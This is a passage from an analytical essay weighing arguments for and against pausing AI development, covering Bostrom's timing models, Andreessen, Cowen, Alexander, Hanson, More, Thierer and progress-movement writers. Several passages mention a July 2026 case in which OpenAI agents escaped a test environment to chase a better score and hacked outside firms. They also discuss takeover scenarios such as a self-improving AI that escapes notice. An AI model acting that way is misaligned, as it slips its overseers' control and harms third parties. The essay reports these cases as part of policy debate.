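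A pause can raise the risk of extinction if a rival overtakes the country that pauses. Suppose a one-year pause would make the leading country's AI one percentage point less likely to cause extinction, but there is a 20% chance that a rival overtakes it with a system ten points more dangerous. The pause then raises the expected risk by 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). If the rival's system is only two points more dangerous, the pause lowers the risk by 0.4 points, which is worth a year's delay unless AI would prevent more than about half of all deaths that year. A country that pauses alone is therefore betting that its rival will be cautious, while an agreement that the rival keeps avoids most of the problem.

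Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies lose to autocracies, leaving everyone worse off. But this partly undercuts his argument that slowing AI is a form of murder. If a pause lets a rival build the same AI on schedule, the cures may also arrive on schedule, and fewer people would die waiting for them.

### If future people count

So far the sum has counted only people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) also counted everyone who might live later. The paper's opening resembles e/acc writing from nineteen years later. Bostrom writes that suns are "illuminating and heating empty rooms" and that energy that could have supported happy lives is going to waste. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has ten trillion stars, and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them therefore loses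 more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although it looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people could delay technology by years or decades at most, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that calculation, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about one in a billion, a threshold several million times lower than the highest one in the table.

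Few people should put much trust in a number like that, since it depends on a human future of billions of years and on giving possible people the same weight as actual ones. It would also justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. Accelerationists can also argue against a pause while accepting the whole framework. Existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a pause that became a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe. If a pause raised the risk of a permanent ban by more than it reduced the other existential risks, the argument of *Astronomical Waste* would be a reason not to pause.

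Bostrom also argued that someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway should put much more weight on speed, because those people may die of old age before the benefits arrive.

Bostrom returned to that view in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution under the same title in February 2026. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because 170,000 people already die every day.

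His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it. He supposes that superintelligence could lead to medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

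The 97% figure is not a recommendation. It cannot be used to decide whether to wait for a safer launch, and it comes from a calculation that ranks a 3% chance of living 1,400 years slightly above a certainty of living 40. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

His later models allow for waiting. They measure the delay from when a launch becomes possible and assume that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. With a starting risk of 5% and a 10% reduction a year, the best choice in the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 20%, it is to wait about eight months, and at 50%, more than nine years. Very slow safety progress often favours an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

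These models overstate how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes that one person in forty dies each year, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. In a world of 8.2 billion, that would be 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the true number. The gap would narrow over a long delay as today's young people aged.

In a more realistic version, Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a working AGI, when researchers can finally test the real system. He therefore often recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This supports the accelerationists against a pause today, but the later pause would come just when a company would be most eager to release its product. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong.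 It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move the work to less cooperative countries or the military, or require an enforcement apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

The comparison with surgery has a weakness, because a patient decides for himself, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everybody. Bostrom admits that people's interests differ, since the old and the sick have less to lose by hurrying than the young and healthy. He also left future people out of the analysis and said that it does not by itself imply any particular policy. The paper therefore does not show a conversion to accelerationism. Bostrom said in 2003 that the answer depends on whose lives count, and in 2026 he worked out in detail the case where only existing people do.

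### Replies, and what Andreessen has said since

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a long reply to Andreessen's June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, though some accounts describe it as a reply to the manifesto. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen called the fears about AI an "irrational" moral panic in the essay and told readers not to let the "thought police" suppress AI. Andreessen (2023) also described AI as something that people own and control "like any other technology". He argued that it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

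Patel replied that a disaster can happen without anyone wanting it. The people who built the Chernobyl reactor did not want it to melt down. He added that AI is unlike a toaster because it is "potentially more powerful than any human". One of Patel's readers objected that Andreessen had promised only to augment human intelligence, never to surpass it. That was a fair reading of the June essay, but it is harder to reconcile with the manifesto, in which Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff" to "unimagined heights". The toaster argument is also weaker now, because the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment pursued a better score without being alive.

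Patel thought that if China developed AI first, much of the harm would come from its neglect of work to prevent misalignment. Another reader thought China had every reason to do that work, because its rulers want obedient machines. Either way, someone who thinks misaligned AI is impossible can't count it among the dangers of losing the race. Andreessen can still object to the separate danger of a victory for autocracy.

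Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, answered the manifesto itself in a post on X that begins "I am a techno-optimist, too" (quoted in Jones, 2023, *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*). He argued that being optimistic about the long run means finding and dealing with the risks, and that the people who point them out are not the enemy. I see no good rebuttal to this as a point about optimism.

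But it leaves the question of delay open, because two optimists who take the risks equally seriously can disagree about whether waiting a year would reduce them. Jones also noticed that at a conference the next day, Sam Altman said much the same as Andreessen and caused far less outcry. Both thought safety should not stand in the way of releasing new technology, but Altman did not call anyone an enemy.

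Andreessen has not softened his position since. On the first day of 2026, his firm reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) discussion of the manifesto. That May, Andreessen and Rogan (2026) discussed public fears of automation and surveillance in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, and Andreessen maintained that the long-term effect of AI would be overwhelmingly positive. He still describes AI as adding to people's abilities rather than replacing them.

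Andreessen has become more cautious in his predictions about the pace of change. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he now thinks that utopians and doomers both overestimate how quickly change will come in a messy world of eight billion people. In June, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are regulation, policy choices and infrastructure rather than the technology.

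The claim that any deceleration causes deaths is weaker if hospitals and regulators can't keep up with the AI that already exists. Getting a better model a year earlier may then save few people, because its discoveries would face the same delays. In that case, speeding up drug approval might save more lives than speeding up AI.

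## How libertarian and pro-progress writers received the 2023 call for a pause

Seven months before Andreessen published his manifesto, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, released an open letter asking for a pause in AI. Most of the libertarian and pro-progress writers who responded opposed it, though for different reasons, some of them incompatible.

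### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules requiring systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers said they did not want to halt AI development in general. They pointed out that society had already held back other technologies, including human cloning.

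"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also called for measures that would outlast the six-month pause, including new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, and liability for harm. It said developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. That is very close to the precautionary principle, and a libertarian could object to it even if a six-month pause seemed harmless.

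By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. Besides Musk and Bengio, the signers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Signers from AI companies included Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, and three research scientists at DeepMind. The co-founders of Skype, Pinterest and the cryptocurrency company Ripple signed too, so it would be hard to call the signers enemies of technology. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little, as he explained in TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

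### Whether anyone can know the odds

The economist Tyler Cowen made his case on 27 March 2023, two days before the letter reached the news. He published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded, and The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*.

Cowen argues that nearly all living Americans have grown up "outside of history", with their country dominant in the world and no radical change in technology. He says AI will end at least the second condition. Nobody can predict what will follow, just as nobody foresaw, when printing began, that it would help bring about the scientific revolution and religious wars. He recommends "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also distrusts long arguments about doom, because he thinks destruction is much easier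 to describe than how a complicated society might hold together, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they talk about the future.

Cowen's reason for going ahead is that there is no "ongoing stasis" to preserve. He thinks the quiet period is ending anyway, with Ukraine and Taiwan as well as AI, so Americans will face radical uncertainty whatever they do and may as well get the benefits of more intelligence. If they wait, he expects a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He sees no hope of an international agreement, since governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization.

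Cowen made a mild version of the statist charge. He thought people worried about AI were too ready to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk, according to the summary of EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He did not oppose safety research and had funded some through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander gives the example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they would not conclude that there was no need to worry.

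Alexander considers several ways to rescue Cowen's argument. One is to say that no invention has ever killed everyone, so the base rate (how often such a thing has happened before) is about zero. But one could also count the times a more intelligent species has succeeded its predecessor, and he says the predecessor died out every time, for a base rate of about 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument about what AI is like, which Cowen avoids. Listing a hundred things the aliens could want and giving extinction a 1% chance doesn't work either, because the items aren't equally likely and anyone could lower the risk by adding more.

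Alexander is right about this, and a simple calculation strengthens the point. Suppose someone finds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance equally believable. Given that uncertainty, they should act on the average, about 10%, which is far higher than the reassuring figure of 0.1%.

Alexander's own rule for ignorance has a similar problem, though. He says that if you know nothing at all about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. By that rule, "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone immortal" and "AI will change very little" each get 50%. But at most one of the three will happen, so their probabilities can't add up to 150%. Total ignorance gives no usable probability for or against extinction. Alexander's 33% for extinction comes from years of thinking about the question, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

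Cowen isn't really agnostic either, because he has opinions about the odds. He expects the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad", and he told The Point, in an interview quoted in *Tyler Cowen* on Stanford's Book Haven blog, that he had never been convinced that AI would destroy the world. If no one can foresee the effects of AI, he has no basis for predicting that it will prolong American dominance.

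Alexander's reply does not address Cowen's point about stasis, which is the stronger half of Cowen's essay. Cowen compares two dangerous futures, while Alexander considers only one. But the point is a weak objection to a six-month pause, because even if society cannot stay as it is, it still has reason to examine AI's risks before going further.

One reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a reply on LessWrong, also pointed out that an engineer can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down, even though nobody can predict what nuclear power will do to civilisation over a century. Warnings about misaligned AI are meant to be like the engineer's prediction. But reactor engineers have a well-tested theory of reactors, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so both the warnings and assurances that an AI design is sound deserve less confidence than the engineer's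 prediction.

### Whether AI differs from other descendants

The economist Robin Hanson asked why people should fear AI more than they fear their own descendants. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it changes at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, ten years would bring as much change as five centuries do now. Our descendants would then be unaligned, in AI safety terms, with values we might find appalling, and some of them would be more powerful than us while we were still alive.

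Hanson concludes that much of the fear of AI is fear of change, which people usually avoid feeling by not picturing the future clearly. He says the public did picture nuclear power clearly and in effect voted against it. He worries that the public will do the same to AI and then to the next big invention, until progress stops. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he complains that fear has already kept the world from having flying cars.

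Robin Hanson asked his Twitter followers why they trusted future humans more than future AIs, and reports that they couldn't say much about why. One fairly good explanation is that people in very different cultures still share the same kind of body and a set of inherited feelings, and grandchildren who despise their grandparents' religion seldom let them starve. An AI doesn't inherit any of this. It may pick up some of it from the human writing it learns from, which helps Hanson's case, but how much it picks up is one of the main questions safety researchers are trying to answer. A commenter on the essay added that the death of all humans seems an important difference between the two futures. Hanson would answer that rapid cultural change doesn't guarantee the survival of older generations either.

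Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) describes the future he thinks most likely, "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs and customers drop the ones that behave badly. He expects most of the harm from a misaligned system to fall on its maker and users, which gives them good reason to test it, including in unusual situations where it might deceive them. The worst failures would resemble a manager stealing from a company's owners. If some failures would hurt outsiders more than makers and users, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require companies to insure themselves. For workers, he suggests insurance that pays out only if AI suddenly takes most jobs.

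He also thinks safety advocates overlook the danger that enslaving AIs capable of resenting it may provoke a revolt, so refusing them freedom out of fear could cause the violence people feared. He gave much less than a 1% chance to the scenario his followers feared most, in which one AI suddenly improves itself, escapes notice and takes over, because it requires several things that are each rare in the history of technology, such as a very large advance that one project keeps secret for a long time.

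### How many things have to go wrong

Max More, who founded the extropians, also thought disaster would require too many unlikely steps. His opposition was a setback for anyone who hoped the movement would side with Yudkowsky. "The 6-month moratorium is a terrible idea," he wrote in *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress*, an essay that *AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023) quotes and summarises.

More's reasons were partly practical. He argued that China and Russia would not comply, and that a pause would delay medical research and work on extending life. It might also create a "hardware overhang", in which chips would keep getting better and more plentiful while nobody trained larger models, so progress would jump when the pause ended. That danger grows with the length of the pause and would be small over six months.

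More also doubted that a superintelligent AI would harm people. He cited comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, when each specializes in what it is relatively best at. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on, and it assumes that the stronger party would rather trade than take what it wants by force. He also argued that many AIs with conflicting goals would compete, making it less likely that any one of them could take over.

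In June he published a second essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. It included the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight properties an AI would need to have, all at once, before it could cause a catastrophe, including being really intelligent, uncontrollable, deceptive and unique. Multiplying the eight probabilities gives a small number, 0.4% if each is 50%.

Wood (2023) objected in *The rise of AI* that advanced AI could go wrong in many ways, including hacking, design flaws and bad interactions between systems, so one should add the probabilities rather than multiply them. If four independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18.5%.

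Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the results depend on the inputs. If each of the eight conditions is 90% likely, the product is 43%. The conditions also tend to occur together, since an AI that improves itself is probably harder to control, and each probability has to be estimated assuming the earlier conditions are met. Not all eight are necessary, because several AIs could cause a catastrophe together, so "unique" should not be on the list.

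In the comments under Wood's post, More said he had been uneasy about multiplying and conceded that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, though he still thought a list of obstacles suited the particular doom scenario he had been attacking. He denied wanting AI as fast as possible and pointed out that his essay listed measures that would slow development compared with doing nothing. He wanted to hold developers and users to account through liability, product recalls and insurance, and he had also opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems. He rejected a central "Department of AI" because he expected it to behave like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he thought Wood ignored how often regulators end up serving the industry.

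That is consistent with his proactionary principle. It also puts More some distance from Andreessen, who wrote that any deceleration would cost lives.

### Whether existing law is enough

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is the best-known advocate of permissionless innovation in AI policy. In *Thierer Testimony* (2024), he told Congress that America had allowed digital technologies to be "born free" and dealt with concerns afterwards through flexible rules. He had applied the same view to the pause in April 2023, when he described the reaction to AI in *On Pausing AI* (2023) as the fastest-growing "technopanic" he had seen in 31 years of working on technology policy.

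Thierer, Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution proposed an alternative to a pause. They argued that civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and industry-specific rules already cover AI, and that courts and agencies can develop new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". Their *Stop the AI Pause* recalled that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons, and concluded that good actors would need AI to block bad ones.

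The Soviet example doesn't support that conclusion very well. The United States gave up its biological weapons and kept to the treaty while the Soviets cheated, and hardly anyone now thinks it should have built a matching arsenal. The example does show that a country can break a treaty in secret for years, and Thierer made the same point about global controls on AI. A TIME article excerpted in R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports his view that stopping unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and that China probably wouldn't follow the rules.

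Existing law would probably handle a biased hiring program or a defective medical device, but it is much less suited to the harms the signers feared most. Hanson, More and Thierer all rely on liability to some extent, but a company cannot lose more than it has, so it has the same financial reason to prevent a disaster costing ten times its value as one costing a thousand times its value. Compulsory insurance, which Hanson suggests, would help only up to the amount insurers can pay.

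Reason published two responses. One called the pause a bad idea that wouldn't work anyway, and argued that people advance through trial and error and would do the same with AI. The other, from June, argued from failed prophecies, citing the geologist Colin Campbell's 2002 prediction that oil production would peak around 2022 and that the consequences might include human extinction (Reason, 2023). The first people to call themselves doomers feared peak oil, so the comparison was apt, but past false alarms don't show that a new warning is false.

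Bloomberg Opinion's editors, whom Thierer quotes with approval, were more relaxed about the pause itself. They thought six months would do little to halt progress, and they found it hard to see much harm in a brief pause that made people think about safety. But they expected it to grow into a general opposition to progress, because nobody can ever be fully confident that a technology will have only good effects. The letter set a lower standard, asking only that the risks be manageable. Still, the signers did not say who would decide when that standard had been met, and a regulator with that power could keep extending the pause.

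### Writers who shared the fear but not the remedy

Few libertarians seem to have backed the letter outright, but some people with similar instincts agreed that the danger was real and disagreed only about what to do.

Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist who distrusts centralised authority, generally agreed with Yudkowsky about the risk, which he called "momentous". He opposed a moratorium because secretive groups would carry on and hardware was getting cheaper. He wanted to spread power more widely, though he admitted that he didn't know the details.

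The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is not known as a libertarian, objected to the letter's reasoning. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he wrote that he disagreed with Yudkowsky but found his position consistent. Yudkowsky could say why AI differs from every earlier technology (it could become to us what we are to orangutans) and when it would be safe to continue (when we understand our AIs well enough to explain mathematically why they won't do anything bad). Aaronson was "deeply confused" by people who had signed the letter. A coalition that included people worried about propaganda, jobs and extinction was unlikely to agree on when the pause should end.

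Alexander thinks American society excels at strangling innovation, but he ended his reply to Cowen by joking that it had at last met a problem that only obstructionists and overactive regulators could solve. Later in 2023, in *Pause For Thought*, he described several kinds of pause, including a "surgical" one. The reasoning behind the surgical pause is that alignment research goes better when researchers have more advanced AIs to experiment on, so the best six months to pause would be right before someone could build a dangerous system. The pause should also be shorter than the lead over China, or the lead will disappear. This version answers much of More and Cowen's criticism, but someone would have to recognise the right moment, and Cowen would doubt that anyone could.

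### What happened after the letter

No laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. The day after the letter made news, Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded. *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense* describes a Senate hearing that spring at which the Republican senator Mike Rounds said the greater risk lay in pausing "while our competitors leap ahead of us". By October, Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, was asking for safety standards and complaining of a "race to the bottom" in a Guardian interview quoted in Slashdot's *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'*.

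Because there was no pause, nobody knows whether one would have caused a hardware overhang or let China catch up. Later events are relevant to some of the other objections, however.

The Bloomberg editors were partly right that requests would grow. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, a delay more than 25 times as long as the pause requested in 2023. But that pause never took place, so the new proposal can't have grown out of it, and the target is still superintelligence, not technology in general.

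Cowen and More doubted that rivals would ever cooperate. In September 2026 the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, which is more agreement than either writer seemed to expect. But endorsing a slower pace is easier than slowing down, and their statement is little evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

Hanson and More have been fairly accurate about competition so far. Several companies have systems of similar ability, and no single AI has left the rest behind. Hanson's account of who is harmed by mistakes looks worse. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 were undergoing the kind of testing he had expected companies to do, and they hacked outside firms that had no part in it. His proposal to extend liability was meant for such cases and would probably have been adequate for this one. More's advice to keep powerful AI away from dangerous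 systems assumed that people would choose what the AI was connected to, but these agents found their own way out.

The letter's timing now looks poor, even by the standards of people who take the risk seriously. Six months is within the range of delays that Bostrom often favours in his 2026 paper, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, but he would put most of the wait after developers have a working AGI, and in March 2023 they had only GPT-4.

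## Why progress and abundance writers disagree about AI risk

Tyler Cowen, who argued against alarm about AI in 2023, had earlier helped start the progress studies movement. In 2019 he and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, wrote an article in The Atlantic calling for a new field to study what had raised living standards over the past two centuries. The New Atlantis traces the movement to that article and describes abundance as a related movement, whose members want to remove the institutional obstacles to housing, clean energy, public works and research.

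People in the progress and abundance movements disagree about AI risk almost as much as everyone else does. They want faster growth and fewer permits, so nobody can easily call them enemies of progress. If fear of AI were only a distaste for technology, almost none of them would have it.

### AI risk as another scare

James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks fear of AI is mostly a bad habit. In his book *The Conservative Futurist*, he dates America's loss of momentum to about 1972, the year of the last crewed Moon landing, or 1973, when a long recession began. According to *Accelerating to Where?* in The New Atlantis, he thinks productivity growth then stalled and science fiction turned gloomy.

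In *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*, Pethokoukis (2026) argues that slow growth is itself dangerous, because when an economy barely grows, people start to assume that a billionaire's or an immigrant's gain must be their loss. He dreads what another decade or two of this would do to politics. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, humans destroy the thinking machines and forbid anyone to build another. Pethokoukis likens this prohibition to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence. He prefers Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, in which Hari Seldon has worked out mathematically that civilisation will recover from its crises if its guardians keep their nerve.

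The comparison is less comforting than he intends. Seldon had done the calculation, and nobody has done one for AI. Seldon's plan also goes wrong in the second volume, when a mutant called the Mule appears with mental powers that the mathematics did not account for. AI safety advocates have roughly the same worry, that a new kind of mind could break the old patterns.

Pethokoukis also says that advanced AI can speed up the economy even without progress towards superhuman intelligence. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would still allow much of the growth he wants. A stronger objection is that nobody knows where superintelligence begins. Sanders has proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years, so a cautious company would stop well short of anything a prosecutor might call superintelligent and would give up some ordinary improvements.

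In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributes the calls for a permanent ban to an aversion to the risk and disruption of market capitalism. This may be true of some supporters of the ban, but it is an odd explanation for people in the abundance movement, who spend much of their time asking for more building and more disruption.

The Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank that promotes new technologies, makes a more careful complaint. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* grants that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics argue about them sensibly. It objects to "fear appeals and threat inflation", which it says crowd out reasoned discussion and push policymakers towards extreme steps. The criticism is fair for some headlines. But to tell whether somebody has inflated a threat, one must know roughly how large it is, and the two sides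 disagree about that.

Critics on the left accuse the abundance movement of being too fond of AI. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* describes it as deeply techno-optimist and pro-AI. One example is Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman who lobbied for OpenAI and the software company Oracle before she launched a centrist group that took up the abundance agenda. Critics made this charge and the opposite one, that the movement is too frightened of AI, within about a year of each other, and both could be right about different members.

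### Safety as a part of progress

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress, a nonprofit that supports progress studies, instead treats safety as one of the goals of progress. In his essay *Towards a philosophy of safety* (2022), it is something people have to work for, like speed or low cost. For example, early American railway brakemen climbed along the tops of moving trains and often lost fingers coupling the cars, until engineers invented air brakes and automatic couplers. Congress then required both in 1893, so engineers and lawmakers both helped make the work safer.

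The Institute for Progress, a think tank founded in Washington in 2022, has applied this outlook to policy. In 2025 it published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposed projects for government and philanthropy to fund. One would use AI to rewrite old, easily hacked software in a safer programming language. A libertarian might object to the public money, but the project would not require anyone to get permission before releasing an AI model.

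This approach works best when engineers know what they are trying to fix. More secure software would stop many break-ins, whether by a person or an AI, but it would not show whether a powerful system shares its developers' goals. People who agree with Crawford that safety is an achievement can still disagree about whether to wait or press on if the technology is ready before it is safe.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has written at length in defence of progress, also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The distinction is useful because people can work on making AI safe without expecting it to cause a catastrophe.

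### Growth with one exception

Other pro-growth writers think superintelligence may be unlike the technologies they want more of. The blogger Matthew Yglesias, who has argued for a United States of a billion people, takes their case seriously. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), he summarises it as the view that AI will become transformative at an accelerating rate, and that this has a "nontrivial chance" of leading to human extinction.

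Cowen had challenged people worried about AI to turn their forecasts into investments. Yglesias replied that their investment advice had mostly been bullish. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off, and some were betting on a rapid rise in the whole stock market.

An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that shares triple should still buy shares, because money would be worthless to her if everyone died. Someone who is sure that nobody will die should buy them too. Share prices therefore provide very little evidence about the risk of extinction. Cowen could still ask worried people to bet on the smaller problems they expect first, such as rising losses for companies that insure against hacking.

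Yglesias also argues that the economy could survive less investment in AI, because the resources now devoted to it would be put to other uses. This counters one objection to slowing AI but isn't itself a reason to slow it.

Dario Amodei belongs to the AI industry rather than the progress movement, but he is unusually open about holding both attitudes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, so he knows that delay can be deadly, but he still called for a slower pace.

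The best-known abundance writers are harder to place. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson open their book *Abundance* (2025) with a scene from a utopian future of higher productivity. *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025), a hostile account by the Revolving Door Project, describes Thompson nodding as a panel moderator said Klein had hoped to reconcile progressives with Silicon Valley. But in a March 2023 New York Times column, Klein wrote that people must either adapt to AI faster or make an enforceable decision together to slow it down. That puts him close to writers who make an exception for AI, though he left both options open.

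Thompson wrote in 2025 mainly about AI's effects on jobs, investment and people's ability to think, which doesn't place him in any of these camps. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2023 that large language models would not destroy the human race. He was judging that year's chatbots, so it would be unfair to assume he thinks the same of today's agents.

### The lesson of nuclear power

Much of the disagreement is about regulators, and progress writers often argue from the example of nuclear power. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis complained that some of the people who oppose reactors also want to pause AI. Andreessen went further, claiming that you can tell nearly all of someone's other political views from their opinion of nuclear power. If he were right, the abundance movement would not be divided over AI, since most of its members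 like reactors.

In the same interview, Andreessen blamed the failure of Nixon's thousand-reactor plan on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He said that Nixon created the commission and that it then approved no new plant for 40 years. But Gerald Ford signed the law that created the commission, which opened in January 1975, and it went 34 years, from 1978 to 2012, without approving construction of a new reactor. The number of working reactors rose from 57 in 1975 to 112 in 1990, as plants already planned or under construction were finished and licensed.

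The commission also did not cause the collapse in orders. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975, which is too fast a fall to blame on an agency in its first year. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis. Most of a thousand one-gigawatt reactors would have had no customers, because running 90% of the time they would produce about 7,900 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice what the United States uses even now.

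A more modest version of the argument is much harder to dismiss. Utilities cancelled orders for more than 100 reactors. A hundred of them would have produced about 790 terawatt-hours a year, or 40% of what American coal plants generated in the early 2000s. In 2023 the environmental engineer Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in the journal Science that soot from those coal plants killed about 43,000 older Americans a year between 1999 and 2007. If the hundred reactors had replaced coal, they would have prevented about 17,000 of those deaths each year.

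Weak demand and high interest rates also contributed to the cancellations, and economists dispute how much regulation mattered. But if regulation caused even a quarter of the cancellations, excessive caution killed about 4,000 people a year. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at any American nuclear power plant, caused no identifiable deaths. So progress writers have good reason to distrust a regulator that is held responsible for accidents but not for the failure to build plants.

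The same figures also provide some evidence in favor of regulation. Henneman and colleagues estimate that deaths from coal soot had fallen to about 1,600 a year by 2020. By then, power companies had closed many plants and fitted others with filters and scrubbers, often because federal rules required it.

After a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because they feared that another accident at any one of them could close them all. Around 1980, the average American reactor produced less than 60% of its maximum output. By the early 2000s it produced about 90%, and emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. This fits Crawford's view well, since the plants became safer and more productive together. But the companies set up these inspections only after the accident, and the inspectors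 were backed by a federal agency that could shut a plant that ignored them.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, thinks people around her worry far too much about overregulating AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she argues that overregulation would do very little harm compared with underregulation, and that a country that stopped developing AI would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the opposite view to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again.

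Nuclear power is an awkward case for her second claim, because Americans had a useful technology and started almost no new plants for a generation. The technology survived because France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors, but under a worldwide halt to AI, no country would be left to continue as France did.

Her first claim holds up better, provided the danger is real. Even if the cancelled reactors would have saved 17,000 lives in each of the 34 years, the total is about 580,000. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about 140 times as many. Nuclear history is good evidence of the harm that excessive caution can do, but we can't tell from it whether AI is more like a reactor or unlike anything built before.

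Abundance writers developed a similar distrust of permits from housing. When a city lets neighbours object to every building, it gets too few buildings, and the people who would have lived in them have no vote. But housing differs from AI in that a bad block of flats harms one street, and the city can knock it down. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits a magazine sympathetic to abundance, points to another difference. In a passage the Revolving Door Project quotes, she writes that developers have little trouble building data centres, so they don't need a movement like the one for housing.

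### Whether the warnings will come in time

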